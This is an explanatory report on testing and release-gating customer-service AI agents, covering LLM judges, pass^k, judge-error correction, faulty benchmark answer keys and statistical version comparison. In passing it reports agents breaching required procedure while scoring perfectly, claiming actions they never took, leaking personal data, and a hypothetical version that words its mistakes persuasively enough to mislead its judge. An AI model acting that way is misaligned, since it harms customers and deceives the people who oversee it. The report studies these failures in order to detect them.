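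The database doesn't show what the agent told the customer. If someone asks how long they have to return a kettle, the records look the same whether the agent answers 30 days or 90. For 30 of its 507 tasks, *One Success Isn't Reliability* therefore adds a yes-or-no question about the final reply, such as whether the agent avoided disclosing a hotel's confidential classification. A retailer would need such questions far more often, because many customers only want information.

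An agent that correctly refuses a request also leaves the database in the same state as one that says nothing. In some τ-bench tasks, the customer asks for something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

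The final database also doesn't show whether the agent followed the required steps. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark developed with the contact-center company Genesys, tested this on 120 tasks in six regulated fields, including banking and insurance. In one task, a customer disputes a payment by phone, and the bank requires written confirmation. Under US rules, the bank must tell the customer about this requirement and give the address for sending the confirmation. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one mentions the requirement. Across 840 runs with seven models, 69.3% ended with the right records, but only 13.8% also met every process requirement.

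That second figure reflects a strict standard, since a single failed requirement, however minor, fails the run, and some requirements come from company procedure rather than law. But other work has found the same pattern. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) used an automated checker to examine 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect score on τ²-bench, and found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of them.

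### Rules over tool calls

A program can check some of those steps in the trace. The retailer might require the agent to complete the email check before sharing any order details, never refund more than the price paid, and never confirm a refund before the refund tool has returned success. Such checks take almost no compute and give the same verdict every time. They are best suited to prohibited actions, such as leaking an address, where the verdict shouldn't depend on a model's judgment.

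Loose rules can pass many conversations that language-model judges fail. Laskar and colleagues graded 17 models on the 500 scenarios they had derived from Dialpad's call archive. Their rules checked whether the agent had called the required tools, whether it had recovered after requesting a tool it didn't have, and whether the conversation had ended. Ministral-8B, a small open model, passed 86.8% of the scenarios by these rules. Five language models judging the same conversations passed 10.8% on average. The rules also ranked Ministral-8B above Qwen3.5-9B, but all five judges ranked it below.

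Tighter rules would narrow that gap, but they can't establish whether a refusal was justified or an explanation was true. Searching the agent's messages for keywords is a poor substitute, because a search for "$40" would also match "I have not been able to refund the $40".

Rules can also be too strict. In Yu and colleagues' standard setup, the agent prepares a request and the host program submits it once the customer has confirmed. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 submit requests itself, the share of fully compliant runs fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. But the grader still contained checks written for the standard setup, including a ban on submitting directly. Without those checks, the share was 18.3%, not significantly different from the original 20.8%. A team that changes how its agent works should therefore reread its rules before concluding from a sudden drop that the agent has become less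 compliant.

Some failures can be found only by reading the conversation. Of the 466 runs in *CXBench* that reached the right result by a faulty process, only the rules caught 38, only a language model caught 329, and both caught the other 99.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a conversation and grades it against written criteria. Laskar and colleagues had each judge decide whether the agent had met the customer's goal or had been right to transfer or decline the case. The judge also scored the agent from 1 to 5 on following the workflow, using tools, respecting prohibitions, communicating and working efficiently, and reported whether the agent had claimed an action it never took. A program then used these answers to decide whether the conversation passed, which required an acceptable outcome, at least a 4 for both workflow and prohibitions, no false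 claims of action and no serious failure under the rules.

The judges received no hint of which model had played the agent. They also had instructions to grade the agent only on information it could have seen. Otherwise, a judge that knows the right answer may penalize the agent for not guessing it.

The table shows the percentage of scenarios that five of the 17 models passed, first under the rules and then under each judge.

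| Model | Rules | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6 | 58.6 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 36.6 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 90.0 | 52.0 | 45.2 | 37.0 | 28.8 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4 | 50.6 | 43.0 | 35.2 | 25.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8 | 31.2 | 27.4 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 86.8 | 17.0 | 14.8 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

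GPT-5.4, the best model, passed between 33.8% and 58.6% of the scenarios, depending on the judge. With a release threshold of 50%, it would have passed under two of the judges and failed under the other three. The results differ partly because of the cutoff at 4, since a judge that gives a 4 where another gives a 3 can turn a fail into a pass. Gemma 4 31B gave higher average marks than the other judges on every scale. No person graded the conversations, so nobody knows which pass rate is most accurate.

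The ranking was much steadier. The same three models came first, second and third under all five judges, but the lower places varied more, with GPT-5 ranking anywhere from fifth to seventh. A judge is therefore more useful for comparing agents than for measuring how good any one agent is.

On average, two judges gave the same verdict on 84.2% of conversations. That sounds better than it is, because the judges failed most conversations and would often have agreed by luck. They passed about 20% on average. Two judges who each passed a random 20% would both pass 4% of the conversations and both fail 64%, so they would agree 68% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

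kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The mean over the ten pairs of judges was 0.524, which researchers usually call moderate. The pairs ranged from 0.412 to 0.647. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 agreed most closely, but they come from the same company and may share some of their mistakes.

Even switching between two judges from the same company can change the results. Yu and colleagues regraded 720 runs with GPT-6 Astra in place of GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall share of fully compliant runs changed little, from 13.9% to 14.7%, but one agent's share rose from 21.7% to 28.3%. The retailer should keep the judge's model and instructions fixed while it compares versions, since a change in the judge can also be mistaken for drift.

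A judge sometimes can't reach a conclusion, for instance when part of the trace is missing. Song counts such a conversation as a failure if the question is about safety, but if it is about quality, leaves the conversation out of the pass rate and reports it separately.

### Human reviewers

An AI judge is usually checked against human judgments. Atreya and colleagues, who built NatWest's triage agent, had the bank's experts and GPT-4.1 answer the same yes-or-no questions about the agent's conversations. The experts and the model agreed 79% to 92% of the time on compliance, factual accuracy, relevance and the closing summary (the paper's conclusion gives 76% to 92%), but only about 60% of the time on empathy and on whether the customer would feel frustrated.

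For a yes-or-no question, 60% agreement may be hardly better than chance. Two graders who each answer yes to a random 70% of conversations agree 58% of the time. The study reports no kappa, so even the higher figures are hard to interpret. It also doesn't report how often two experts agreed about empathy. If they seldom agreed, the problem is the question, not the model. The retailer would do better to ask something more specific, such as whether the agent acknowledged the damage before asking for an order number.

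Besides disagreeing with each other, human reviewers are slow and get tired. In a trace with 30 tool calls, they can easily overlook one wrong digit that a program would catch. It makes sense for software to check the records and the order of steps, and for people to review a sample of the judge's verdicts, both passes and fails.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

That sample also makes it possible to correct the pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 90% of the retailer's 1,000 test conversations. Reviewers have found that it passes 95% of good conversations but also 20% of bad ones (all these figures are invented). The 90% is then a mixture:

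0.90 = 0.95 × true rate + 0.20 × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (0.90 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.933

About 933 of the conversations were good and 67 were bad. The judge wrongly failed 47 of the good ones and wrongly passed 13 of the bad ones. Nearly half of its 100 fails were therefore mistakes, and an engineer who trusted them could end up trying to fix problems that don't exist.

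Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. They show that an uncorrected judge makes good agents look worse and bad agents look better. The retailer's judge would understate true pass rates above 80% and overstate those below, so an agent with a true pass rate of 60% would appear to pass 65%. The judge also shrinks differences, so a real improvement of four points appears as three.

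The correction makes the result less certain, because the 95% and the 20% are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + t² × g(1 − g)/G + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/B] / (g − b)²

Here p is the observed pass rate, n the number of judged conversations and t the corrected rate. The judge passes a share g of good conversations and b of bad ones, which we estimate from G good and B bad conversations labeled by reviewers. With 100 labeled conversations of each kind, the standard error of t is about 3.0 points, so the true rate lies roughly between 87% and 99%. That is a margin of 5.9 points either way, compared with 1.9 for the uncorrected 90%.

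Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the 100 good conversations, so judging more conversations hardly helps. Judging 10,000 would still leave a margin of 5.4 points. More human labels would help more, especially for good conversations. All these margins are somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats the 1,000 conversations as independent, and five trials of the same case are not independent.

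The formula divides by the gap between the judge's pass rates for good and bad conversations, which is 75 points here. If the gap is small, slight errors in the estimates can change the result a lot. Overall accuracy is not a reliable measure of the gap, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. A judge that passed every conversation would be right 93% of the time at the retailer but have a gap of zero.

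The labeled conversations also have to resemble the ones under test. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimated judges' error rates on a full set of examples and applied them to easier subsets. Of the 35 corrected values, 30 were above 100%.

A less obvious and more dangerous error arises when a team reuses old error rates for a new agent. Suppose the retailer's next version is worse, with 90% good conversations, but words its mistakes more persuasively. The judge now passes 97% of its good conversations and 40% of its bad ones, for a total of 91.3%. Correcting that total with the old error rates gives 95%, which makes the worse version look better than the old one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind on a real test. On biology questions, one judge's gap was 38 points for one model's answers and 9 points for another's,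 and a comparison that used the same error rates for both ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The retailer should therefore have people label some conversations from every version it compares.

*CXBench* gives an example of a real judge's error rates. An expert graded 120 traces that GPT-5.6 Sol had also graded. The model passed 23 of the 27 that the expert passed (85%) and 10 of the 93 that the expert failed (11%). It would probably make more errors on new traces, because the researchers had used these 120 to refine the judge.

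### Faulty answer keys

All of these graders work only if someone has written down the right result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* praises τ-bench's database comparison for removing subjectivity from the grading. But a person still has to decide what the expected database contains, and if they get it wrong, the grader fails every agent that does the task correctly.

In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel, and others contained the wrong passenger details. The best accuracy on Princeton HAL's leaderboard is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 that remain when the problem tasks are removed.

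Kirgis and colleagues did their own audit and flagged 25 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database, a tool or the grading program. Removing these tasks raised the share of tasks that models passed in all five trials from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models.

A separate audit by researchers at Amazon flagged 24 tasks. The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50, so careful people can evidently disagree about whether a test is fair. Their kappa was 0.64, no higher than that of the closest pair of judges in the Dialpad study.

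Kirgis and colleagues' method would also work for a company's test suite. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that stronger agents failed relatively more often than weaker ones. Language models then read the failed conversations and suggested which tasks were faulty, and a person checked each suggestion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25 faulty tasks but also nine that the researchers considered sound, so the human check was necessary. The models examined only failures, so they could not have found an answer key that gives an agent credit for saying nothing.

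New suites need the same scrutiny before use. Reviewers checked all 580 customer-service tasks in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) by hand and found that 101 needed correcting. At that rate, about 35 of the retailer's 200 cases would be faulty at first. The researchers also gave a person the same kind of tools and some of the tasks that the models had failed in every trial, and the person completed them.

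## Setting the pass rates that block a release

Once the invented retailer has graded its 1,000 test conversations, it has to decide whether the results are good enough for a release. A single overall pass rate, such as 95%, is the simplest release gate, but it would let through some versions that no company should release.

### What the overall rate hides

Song illustrates this with invented figures for an agent that checks customers' product reviews before a shop publishes them. The suite has 200 cases, and a case passes only if all five of its trials succeed. The old version passes 91.0% of the cases but sends too many angry reviews to staff, so an engineer edits the instructions to make it less cautious. The overall pass rate rises to 93.5%, but the new version approves three reviews that contain personal data, such as a complaint about a dead battery that ends with the customer's email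 address.

| Kind of case | Cases | Old version passes | New version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 120 | 114 | 119 |
| Ambiguous reviews or outdated policy | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Reviews the agent has no need to escalate | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| Reviews with personal data | 20 | 20 | 17 |

The new version's counts add up to 191, or 95.5%, so the example has an error. With the correct figure, the new version looks even better overall.

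The overall pass rate weights each kind of failure by how many cases the testers happened to write for it. Personal data makes up a tenth of this suite, so an agent that leaked it in all of those cases could still score 90%. Song therefore reports each kind of case separately and requires 100% on personal data. This requirement blocks the new version. In the example, a third version adds an instruction that the personal-data rule overrides any judgment about tone. It passes all 20 personal-data cases and keeps most of the other gains.

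### pass^k and pass@k

Counting a case as passed only if every trial succeeds is a form of pass^k, the probability that all k trials of a case succeed, averaged over the cases. Yao and colleagues introduced this measure for work such as customer service. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. It suits programming, where software can generate ten solutions and keep one that passes the tests, but is less suited to customer service because a customer gets only one conversation.

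pass@k can make almost any agent look good. As Brooker (2026) points out, something that works 5% of the time has a pass@100 of 99.4%. It is still useful for diagnosis. If the retailer's agent never passes a case in eight trials, it may lack a document or a tool, or the case may be broken. If it passes some trials and fails others, it can do the task but does so unreliably.

To estimate pass^k, a team runs each case n times and counts the successes, c. Suppose the agent succeeds in six of eight trials of the failed kettle refund, and the team wants pass^4. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight trials, and 15 of them contain only successes:

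pass^4 = C(6,4) / C(8,4) = 15/70 = 0.21

For a case that succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate of pass^k is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. The suite's pass^k is the average over all cases. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). In the example that is 100%, because only two of the eight trials failed, so any four must include at least one success.

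Raising the success rate to the fourth power is simpler and gives (6/8)^4 = 0.32, but this method overestimates on average, because a lucky set of trials raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses it anyway, because the estimate above gives zero to any task with fewer than k successes and so can't separate weak models. A release gate doesn't have to rank weak agents. With five trials and k = 5, the simpler method would give a case that failed once 33% credit, while the estimate above would give it none.

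*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that both estimates assume earlier attempts don't affect later ones. They are therefore valid only if the team resets the database before every trial.

### Two agents with the same average

Two agents that each succeed in 90% of trials can have different pass^4 scores. If one has a 10% chance of failing each case, its pass^4 is 0.9^4, or 66%. If the other always handles 180 of the 200 cases correctly and always fails the other 20, its pass^4 is 90%. Any agent with a 90% average has a pass^4 between these two values, as long as the trials of each case are independent.

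A team therefore can't work out pass^k from the overall pass rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds that repeated runs may not be independent, because they can share conditions such as a prompt template or cached data.

If live conversations resembled the suite, both agents would mishandle 2,000 of the retailer's 20,000 conversations a week. But with the agent that has the higher pass^4, the team can read the 20 cases that always fail and fix them or send such requests to staff, whereas the other agent could fail on any request. Inconsistency is also unfair. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. Treating identical requests differently could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

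Real models differ nearly as much as the two imaginary agents. *One Success Isn't Reliability* ran each of its 507 business tasks 20 times per model:

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks always passed | Tasks never passed | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |

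GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average score, but on pass^20, which requires an agent to pass a task in all 20 attempts, GPT-6 Astra scores 46.9% and Kimi-K3 scores 17.6%. Kimi-K3 passed nearly every task at least once, so it can complete far more tasks than it completes reliably.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton paper, tested 15 models for this kind of inconsistency. Each model ran five times on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and on 165 tasks for a general assistant. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's consistency score is (2p − 1)². A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, one that passes four times in five scores 0.36, and one that passes three times in five scores 0.04.

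Average scores were low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to do a task. The models tended to take similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while a wider reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well a model predicts its own success, improved only a little. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on the others.

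The researchers set the models' temperature to zero where they could, so agents running at a higher temperature may be even less consistent. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. In the table above, the more recent GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 give the same result every time on about 75% and 68% of tasks, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4. The finding may therefore be out of date for some models, though not for Kimi-K3, which does so on only 20%. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks.

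A consistency score can't serve as a release gate by itself, because an agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1. pass^k avoids this problem by counting only successes. The Princeton researchers suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot phase, with stricter levels where no person checks its output, but they give no numbers. They keep safety out of their overall score and treat it as a hard constraint, because an average would hide catastrophic behavior in an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

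### Working out thresholds from harm

Song sets a different kind of limit for each kind of failure. Safety rules require 100% under pass^k, with k between 3 and 5, so one prohibited action in one trial blocks the release. Quality rules require a minimum pass rate, such as 95%, and needless escalations have a cap.

Song doesn't derive the 95%, but a company can work out its own rate from the loss it is willing to bear:

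highest acceptable error rate = acceptable weekly loss / (weekly conversations × cost per error)

Suppose the retailer gets 2,000 questions a week about the returns window, each wrong answer costs $40, and the managers accept a loss of $2,000 a week from these errors (all these figures are invented). The agent may then get 50 answers a week wrong, or 2.5%, so the required pass rate is 97.5%. Another 4,000 customers a week ask about delivery dates, where a wrong answer costs only $5. The same weekly loss allows 400 errors, or 10%, so the required pass rate is 90%. The current agent gives an estimated 78 wrong answers a week about the returns window, or 3.9%, so the retailer would block a version that did equally badly in testing.

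The team has to state in the rule that these rates are for single trials. A single-trial rate of 97.5% corresponds to a pass^5 of anywhere from 88% to 97.5%, depending on how the failures are spread across test cases. Song's 95% is a pass^5 threshold, so if failures are spread evenly, the agent needs to succeed in 99% of single trials to reach it.

The calculation also assumes that test cases are as hard as ordinary conversations, but many are harder. The retailer should use the result as a starting point and correct it once it can compare test results with results from live conversations.

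Suppose the retailer's staff could handle another 300 needless escalations a week, which is 1.8% of the 17,000 conversations the agent now completes alone. The suite has 150 cases that call for a resolution, or 750 trials. The cap on needless escalations would therefore allow a new version about 13 more of them in those trials than the current version makes. The 50 cases that call for a refusal or an escalation need their own threshold, because a version that never handed anything over would stay under the cap.

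### How much of a pass rate is luck

A version that passes 190 of 200 cases has a pass rate of 95%, but its long-run rate on cases of this kind could easily be higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.95 and n = 200, it runs from about 91% to 97%.

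A gate that requires 190 passes will therefore make mistakes in both directions:

| Long-run pass rate | Chance that the gate blocks the version |
|---|---|
| 92% | 93% |
| 95% | 42% |
| 97% | 4% |

A version that exactly meets the standard fails the gate 40% of the time, and one that is three percentage points below the standard passes about 7% of the time.

When test cases are repeated, the average pass rate is less precise than the number of trials suggests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports 10,140 trials for each model, with 20 trials per task. If all the trials were independent, the margin of error on GPT-6 Astra's average would be about one point either way. The researchers drew random sets of tasks, keeping each task's 20 results together, and recalculated the average for each set, which gave a margin of four points. If a model always fails a task, running that task 20 times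 gives little more information about other tasks than running it once.

The retailer's margin likewise depends on how the failures are spread. With 200 cases and five trials of each, an agent that fails each case one time in ten has a pass rate of 90%, with a margin of 1.9 points. For an agent that always fails the same 20 cases and passes the rest, the margin is 4.2 points. Running 1,000 different cases once each would bring both margins to 1.9 points. More cases are better than more trials for measuring the pass rate, but somebody has to write them, and one trial per case can't show whether the agent is consistent.

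Splitting the results into categories makes each pass rate less certain. If a version passes 19 of 20 cases in one category, the interval runs from 76% to 99%. Song therefore treats quality thresholds on small sets only as a rough guide. Having many separate gates also blocks more good versions. If each of ten categories has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a good version, and the results are independent, a good version will be blocked about 40% of the time. The retailer should let a few important categories block a release and use the others as warnings.

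The team can also treat some results as inconclusive. If the requirement is 95%, a version that passes at least 197 of 200 cases has a confidence interval entirely above that rate, and one that passes 183 or fewer has an interval entirely below it. Anything from 184 to 196 is inconclusive, and the team can hold such a version while people read the failures and run more cases. The team should also compare the new version with the old one case by case, which can detect smaller differences.

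### When one failure blocks a release

Luck matters even more when the gate allows no failures. Suppose 100 of the retailer's cases give the agent a chance to take a prohibited action, with five trials of each. An agent that fails once in 1,000 trials gets through all 500 without a failure with probability 0.999^500, or 61%, so the gate blocks it 39% of the time. The gate would block an agent that fails once in 10,000 trials about 5% of the time, and one that fails once in 100 trials 99% of the time.

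Whether a block is a mistake depends on what caused the failure. If the agent really reads out another customer's address once in 1,000 conversations, the retailer could face 20 leaks a week, and the block was correct. But the grader or the simulated customer may have caused the failure instead, so somebody should read the trace before anyone repairs the agent. Shi and colleagues found serious simulator mistakes in about 2% of their banking conversations. If one in 20 such mistakes looked like a prohibited action by the agent, the gate would block a perfect agent about 39% of the time.

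A zero limit also gives the team bad incentives. With 200 such cases instead of 100, the chance of a block rises from 39% to 63%, so a team can improve its odds of release by testing less. It can also rerun the tests, since an agent with a 39% chance of being blocked has a 94% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Even a clean run doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. A confirmed prohibited action should therefore count against a version, however many clean runs follow, until the team has changed something that addresses the cause.

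A better response is to take the decision away from the model where possible. In Song's design, the model only proposes an action, and ordinary code outside it decides whether the action goes ahead. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) develops a formal framework for enforcing rules while an agent runs. The rules include preconditions, which must hold before an action, and invariants, which must hold throughout. At the retailer, a precondition could be that the order tool returns nothing until the customer's email matches the account, so the agent has no address to read out before then. An invariant could be that total refunds on an order never exceed the price paid.

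Engineers can test these rules like any other program. Song does this for actions that need a person's approval. One test confirms that the system stops before taking the action, and another confirms that it then follows the person's decision, whether they approve or refuse.

The team should still run the model on these cases and count how often the code stops it. A rising count suggests the agent has become more careless, and a customer whose conversation ends in a blocked request may get poor service. Song also forbids the agent from using another tool to get around a denial.

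Code can't prevent every harmful statement. The host program could send refund confirmations itself, and only after the refund tool reports success, but the agent could still tell a customer that a sparking kettle is safe to use. For statements like that, the retailer has to rely on test cases and on people who read the failures.

### A gate over 38 test runs

Maiorano studied an internal marketing assistant with a release gate. The gate promotes a version if it meets all five thresholds, rolls it back if any measure falls below 70% of its target, and holds it for human review if the shortfall is smaller.

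| Measure | Requirement | Worst result in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 91.5% |
| Context kept over several turns | At least 90% | 100% |
| Response time that 95% of answers meet | Under 15 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% |
| Answers with a source where one is needed | At least 80% | 50% |

The gate promoted 36 runs, held none and rejected two, both because half of the answers that needed a source lacked one. Without the source measure, it would have promoted all 38, but removing the safety measure would not have changed any decisions.

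The two rejections were the first two runs, so the gate may just have caught an unfinished feature. It blocked nothing in the next 36 runs, which could mean that the assistant was good or that the thresholds were low. Maiorano set the threshold for completed tasks 12 to 15 points below what the assistant had achieved before the study. A gate like that will catch a collapse but not a gradual decline. The study provides no evidence about holding a version, the middle option, because no version was held. The assistant also had no outside customers, and nobody could check whether the promoted versions caused harm.

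Two people reviewed 60 answers without seeing the automatic checks' verdicts, and their agreement with the checks was hardly better than chance (kappas of 0.17 and 0.00). This was partly because 16 of the 20 failed answers had failed only for being slow, which the reviewers couldn't see. But a language model that judged the same answers also rejected nine of the 40 that had passed, for faults such as invented product features.

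The safety threshold allows one safety test in 20 to fail, which would be wrong for a customer-service agent. Only two of the 36 promoted runs had a perfect safety score, and those two had just 13 tests each, so a zero-failure rule would have blocked the other 34. Maiorano allows the 5% for borderline requests, and the failures may have been harmless. But the safety score was identical in every run with the same number of tests, whichever version was running. Either the same few tests failed each time or the measure did not respond to changes in the assistant, and in both cases somebody should have looked at the failures.

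## Comparing a new version with the old one

A new version can meet every threshold and still be worse than the one it replaces. If the invented retailer requires a pass rate of 90% and its current agent scores 96%, a new version that scores 92% meets the requirement. The team therefore also has to compare the two versions.

### The same test for both

Both versions should run on the same cases, because otherwise one version may get easier cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with exams. A score of 60% on last year's exam and 50% on this year's may only mean that last year's was easier, but the same gap on a single exam is stronger evidence of a real difference.

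The test doubles, the simulated customer and the judge have to stay the same too. Song requires the team to rerun both versions whenever it revises its test cases. Reusing the old version's stored results would halve the cost, but a rented model may have changed since those results were recorded. The retailer should therefore rerun the old version at least before each release.

When a provider retires a model, Song counts moving the agent to another one as a release, even if nobody at the company has edited anything. The team records the new model in a release manifest, a list of the exact instructions, model, tools and graders that go live together, and tests the new version like any other. If a release goes badly, the team restores everything on the previous manifest. It can restore a model only while the provider still offers it, so the team should compare the two versions well before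 the retirement date.

A newer model can do worse than an older one with the same instructions. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) had several models answer finance questions from retrieved documents and scored how closely the answers stuck to those documents. GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 out of 1, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.39. Maiorano suspects that GPT-5.2 paraphrased more, which this measure penalizes, and that the instructions didn't suit it. Some of the drop may therefore come from the scoring method rather than from worse answers, but a team that upgraded without testing wouldn't have known about the drop.

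### Twelve failures fixed, five new ones

Suppose the retailer runs its 200 cases once with each version and gets these invented results:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 171 | 5 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 12 |

The pass rate has risen from 88% to 91.5%. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results like these, uses only the 17 cases on which the versions differ. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls them fixes and breaks. If neither version were better, each of the 17 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability that 17 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5, in either direction. With X as the number of heads, the exact formula, as *EvoUndo* (2026) gives it, is

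p = 2 × Pr(X ≤ 5) = 2 × 9,402 / 131,072 = 0.14

Two equally good versions would therefore produce a split this uneven about one time in seven. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05. If the new version broke five cases, it would have to fix 15 to meet that threshold.

This result doesn't show that the versions are equally good, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about half a point worse to 7.5 points better. If the versions had run on different cases, the interval would have been wider, from 2.4 points worse to 9.4 points better. With 200 cases, a real gain of the observed size would be statistically significant only about one time in three.

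*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing new versions of agents, counts "no significant drop" as a pass only if the test was large enough to detect a drop that matters. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and goes to a person.

That person should start by reading the five new failures. If the agent read out another customer's address in one of them, the new version should not be released, whatever the p-value. Three of the five might concern gift cards, which would suggest that a recent edit to the gift-card document caused them. Another might have been caused by an error in the simulated customer's messages.

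The team can then run each of the five cases ten more times with both versions. If the new version fails a case nine times and the old one never does, the change almost certainly caused the failures. If both fail about three times in ten, the original difference was probably luck. The team should use these reruns only for diagnosis, not in the overall comparison, because cases picked for their failures tend to fail less often when rerun.

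To find out whether the new version is better overall, the team needs more cases, or more trials of every case. At the same rates, 400 cases would give about 24 fixes and 10 breaks, with a p-value of about 0.02. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the team would need roughly 570 cases. It should decide in advance how many to add, because adding a few at a time and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 produces too many false positives.

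### Repeated trials are not extra cases

If each version is run only once, chance can account for much of the difference between them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* ran each of its coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a gain of two or three points from a single run may be noise. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that McNemar's test doesn't measure how much the results would differ if the run were repeated. An easy way to estimate this variation is to run the old version twice and compare the results. If 15 cases change between those two runs, then 17 changes between the old and new versions are about what chance alone would produce.

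Running each case five times gives a steadier result, but counting each trial as a separate case is a serious mistake. If the same 17 cases differ in the same way in every trial, this method counts 60 fixes and 25 breaks, and the p-value falls from 0.14 to about 0.0002, even though the evidence still comes from only 17 cases.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, explain how much repeated trials are worth. With n cases and T trials of each, the variance of the average pass rate is

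variance = B/n + W/(nT)

where B is the variance between cases, because some are harder than others, and W is the variance between trials of the same case. More trials shrink only the second term. The share of the total variance that lies between cases, B/(B + W), is called the intraclass correlation. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, it ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. In that range, the retailer's 1,000 trials would be worth only about 245 to 450 independent cases.

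For each case, the team can subtract the old version's success rate from the new version's. It can then use a bootstrap, in which a program draws 200 cases at random from the suite, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. The program does this thousands of times. If fewer than 2.5% of the averages are zero or below, the gain is statistically significant at the usual level.

Variants of one incident should also be grouped, since an agent that mishandles one version of the kettle refund will often mishandle the others. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) has 600 test requests derived from 60 originals, and groups them into 60 clusters to calculate the margin of error. The retailer's bootstrap should likewise draw whole families of variants.

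Extra trials can still be very useful when two versions are similar. In the retailer's example, the margin of error is four points either way. Running five trials per case would cut it to about 1.8 points if all 17 differences were luck, but would leave it at four if all 17 were consistent. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that luck usually accounted for more of the noise in a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to be told apart on separate questions, by 8 points on the same questions, and by only 2 to 4 points when each model's results were also averaged over many attempts. Most of the models and tests were not for customer service, so the retailer should check its own traces before counting on so large a gain.

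### Running fewer cases

Running 200 cases five times on each version takes 2,000 conversations. Bhardwaj estimates that a check with 5,000 runs of a complex agent could cost $25,000 to $75,000, or $5 to $15 a run. Most customer-service conversations should cost far less. The 7,605 trials in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227, or about three cents each. Time can be the bigger problem, because an engineer who has to wait hours for a result will test less often.

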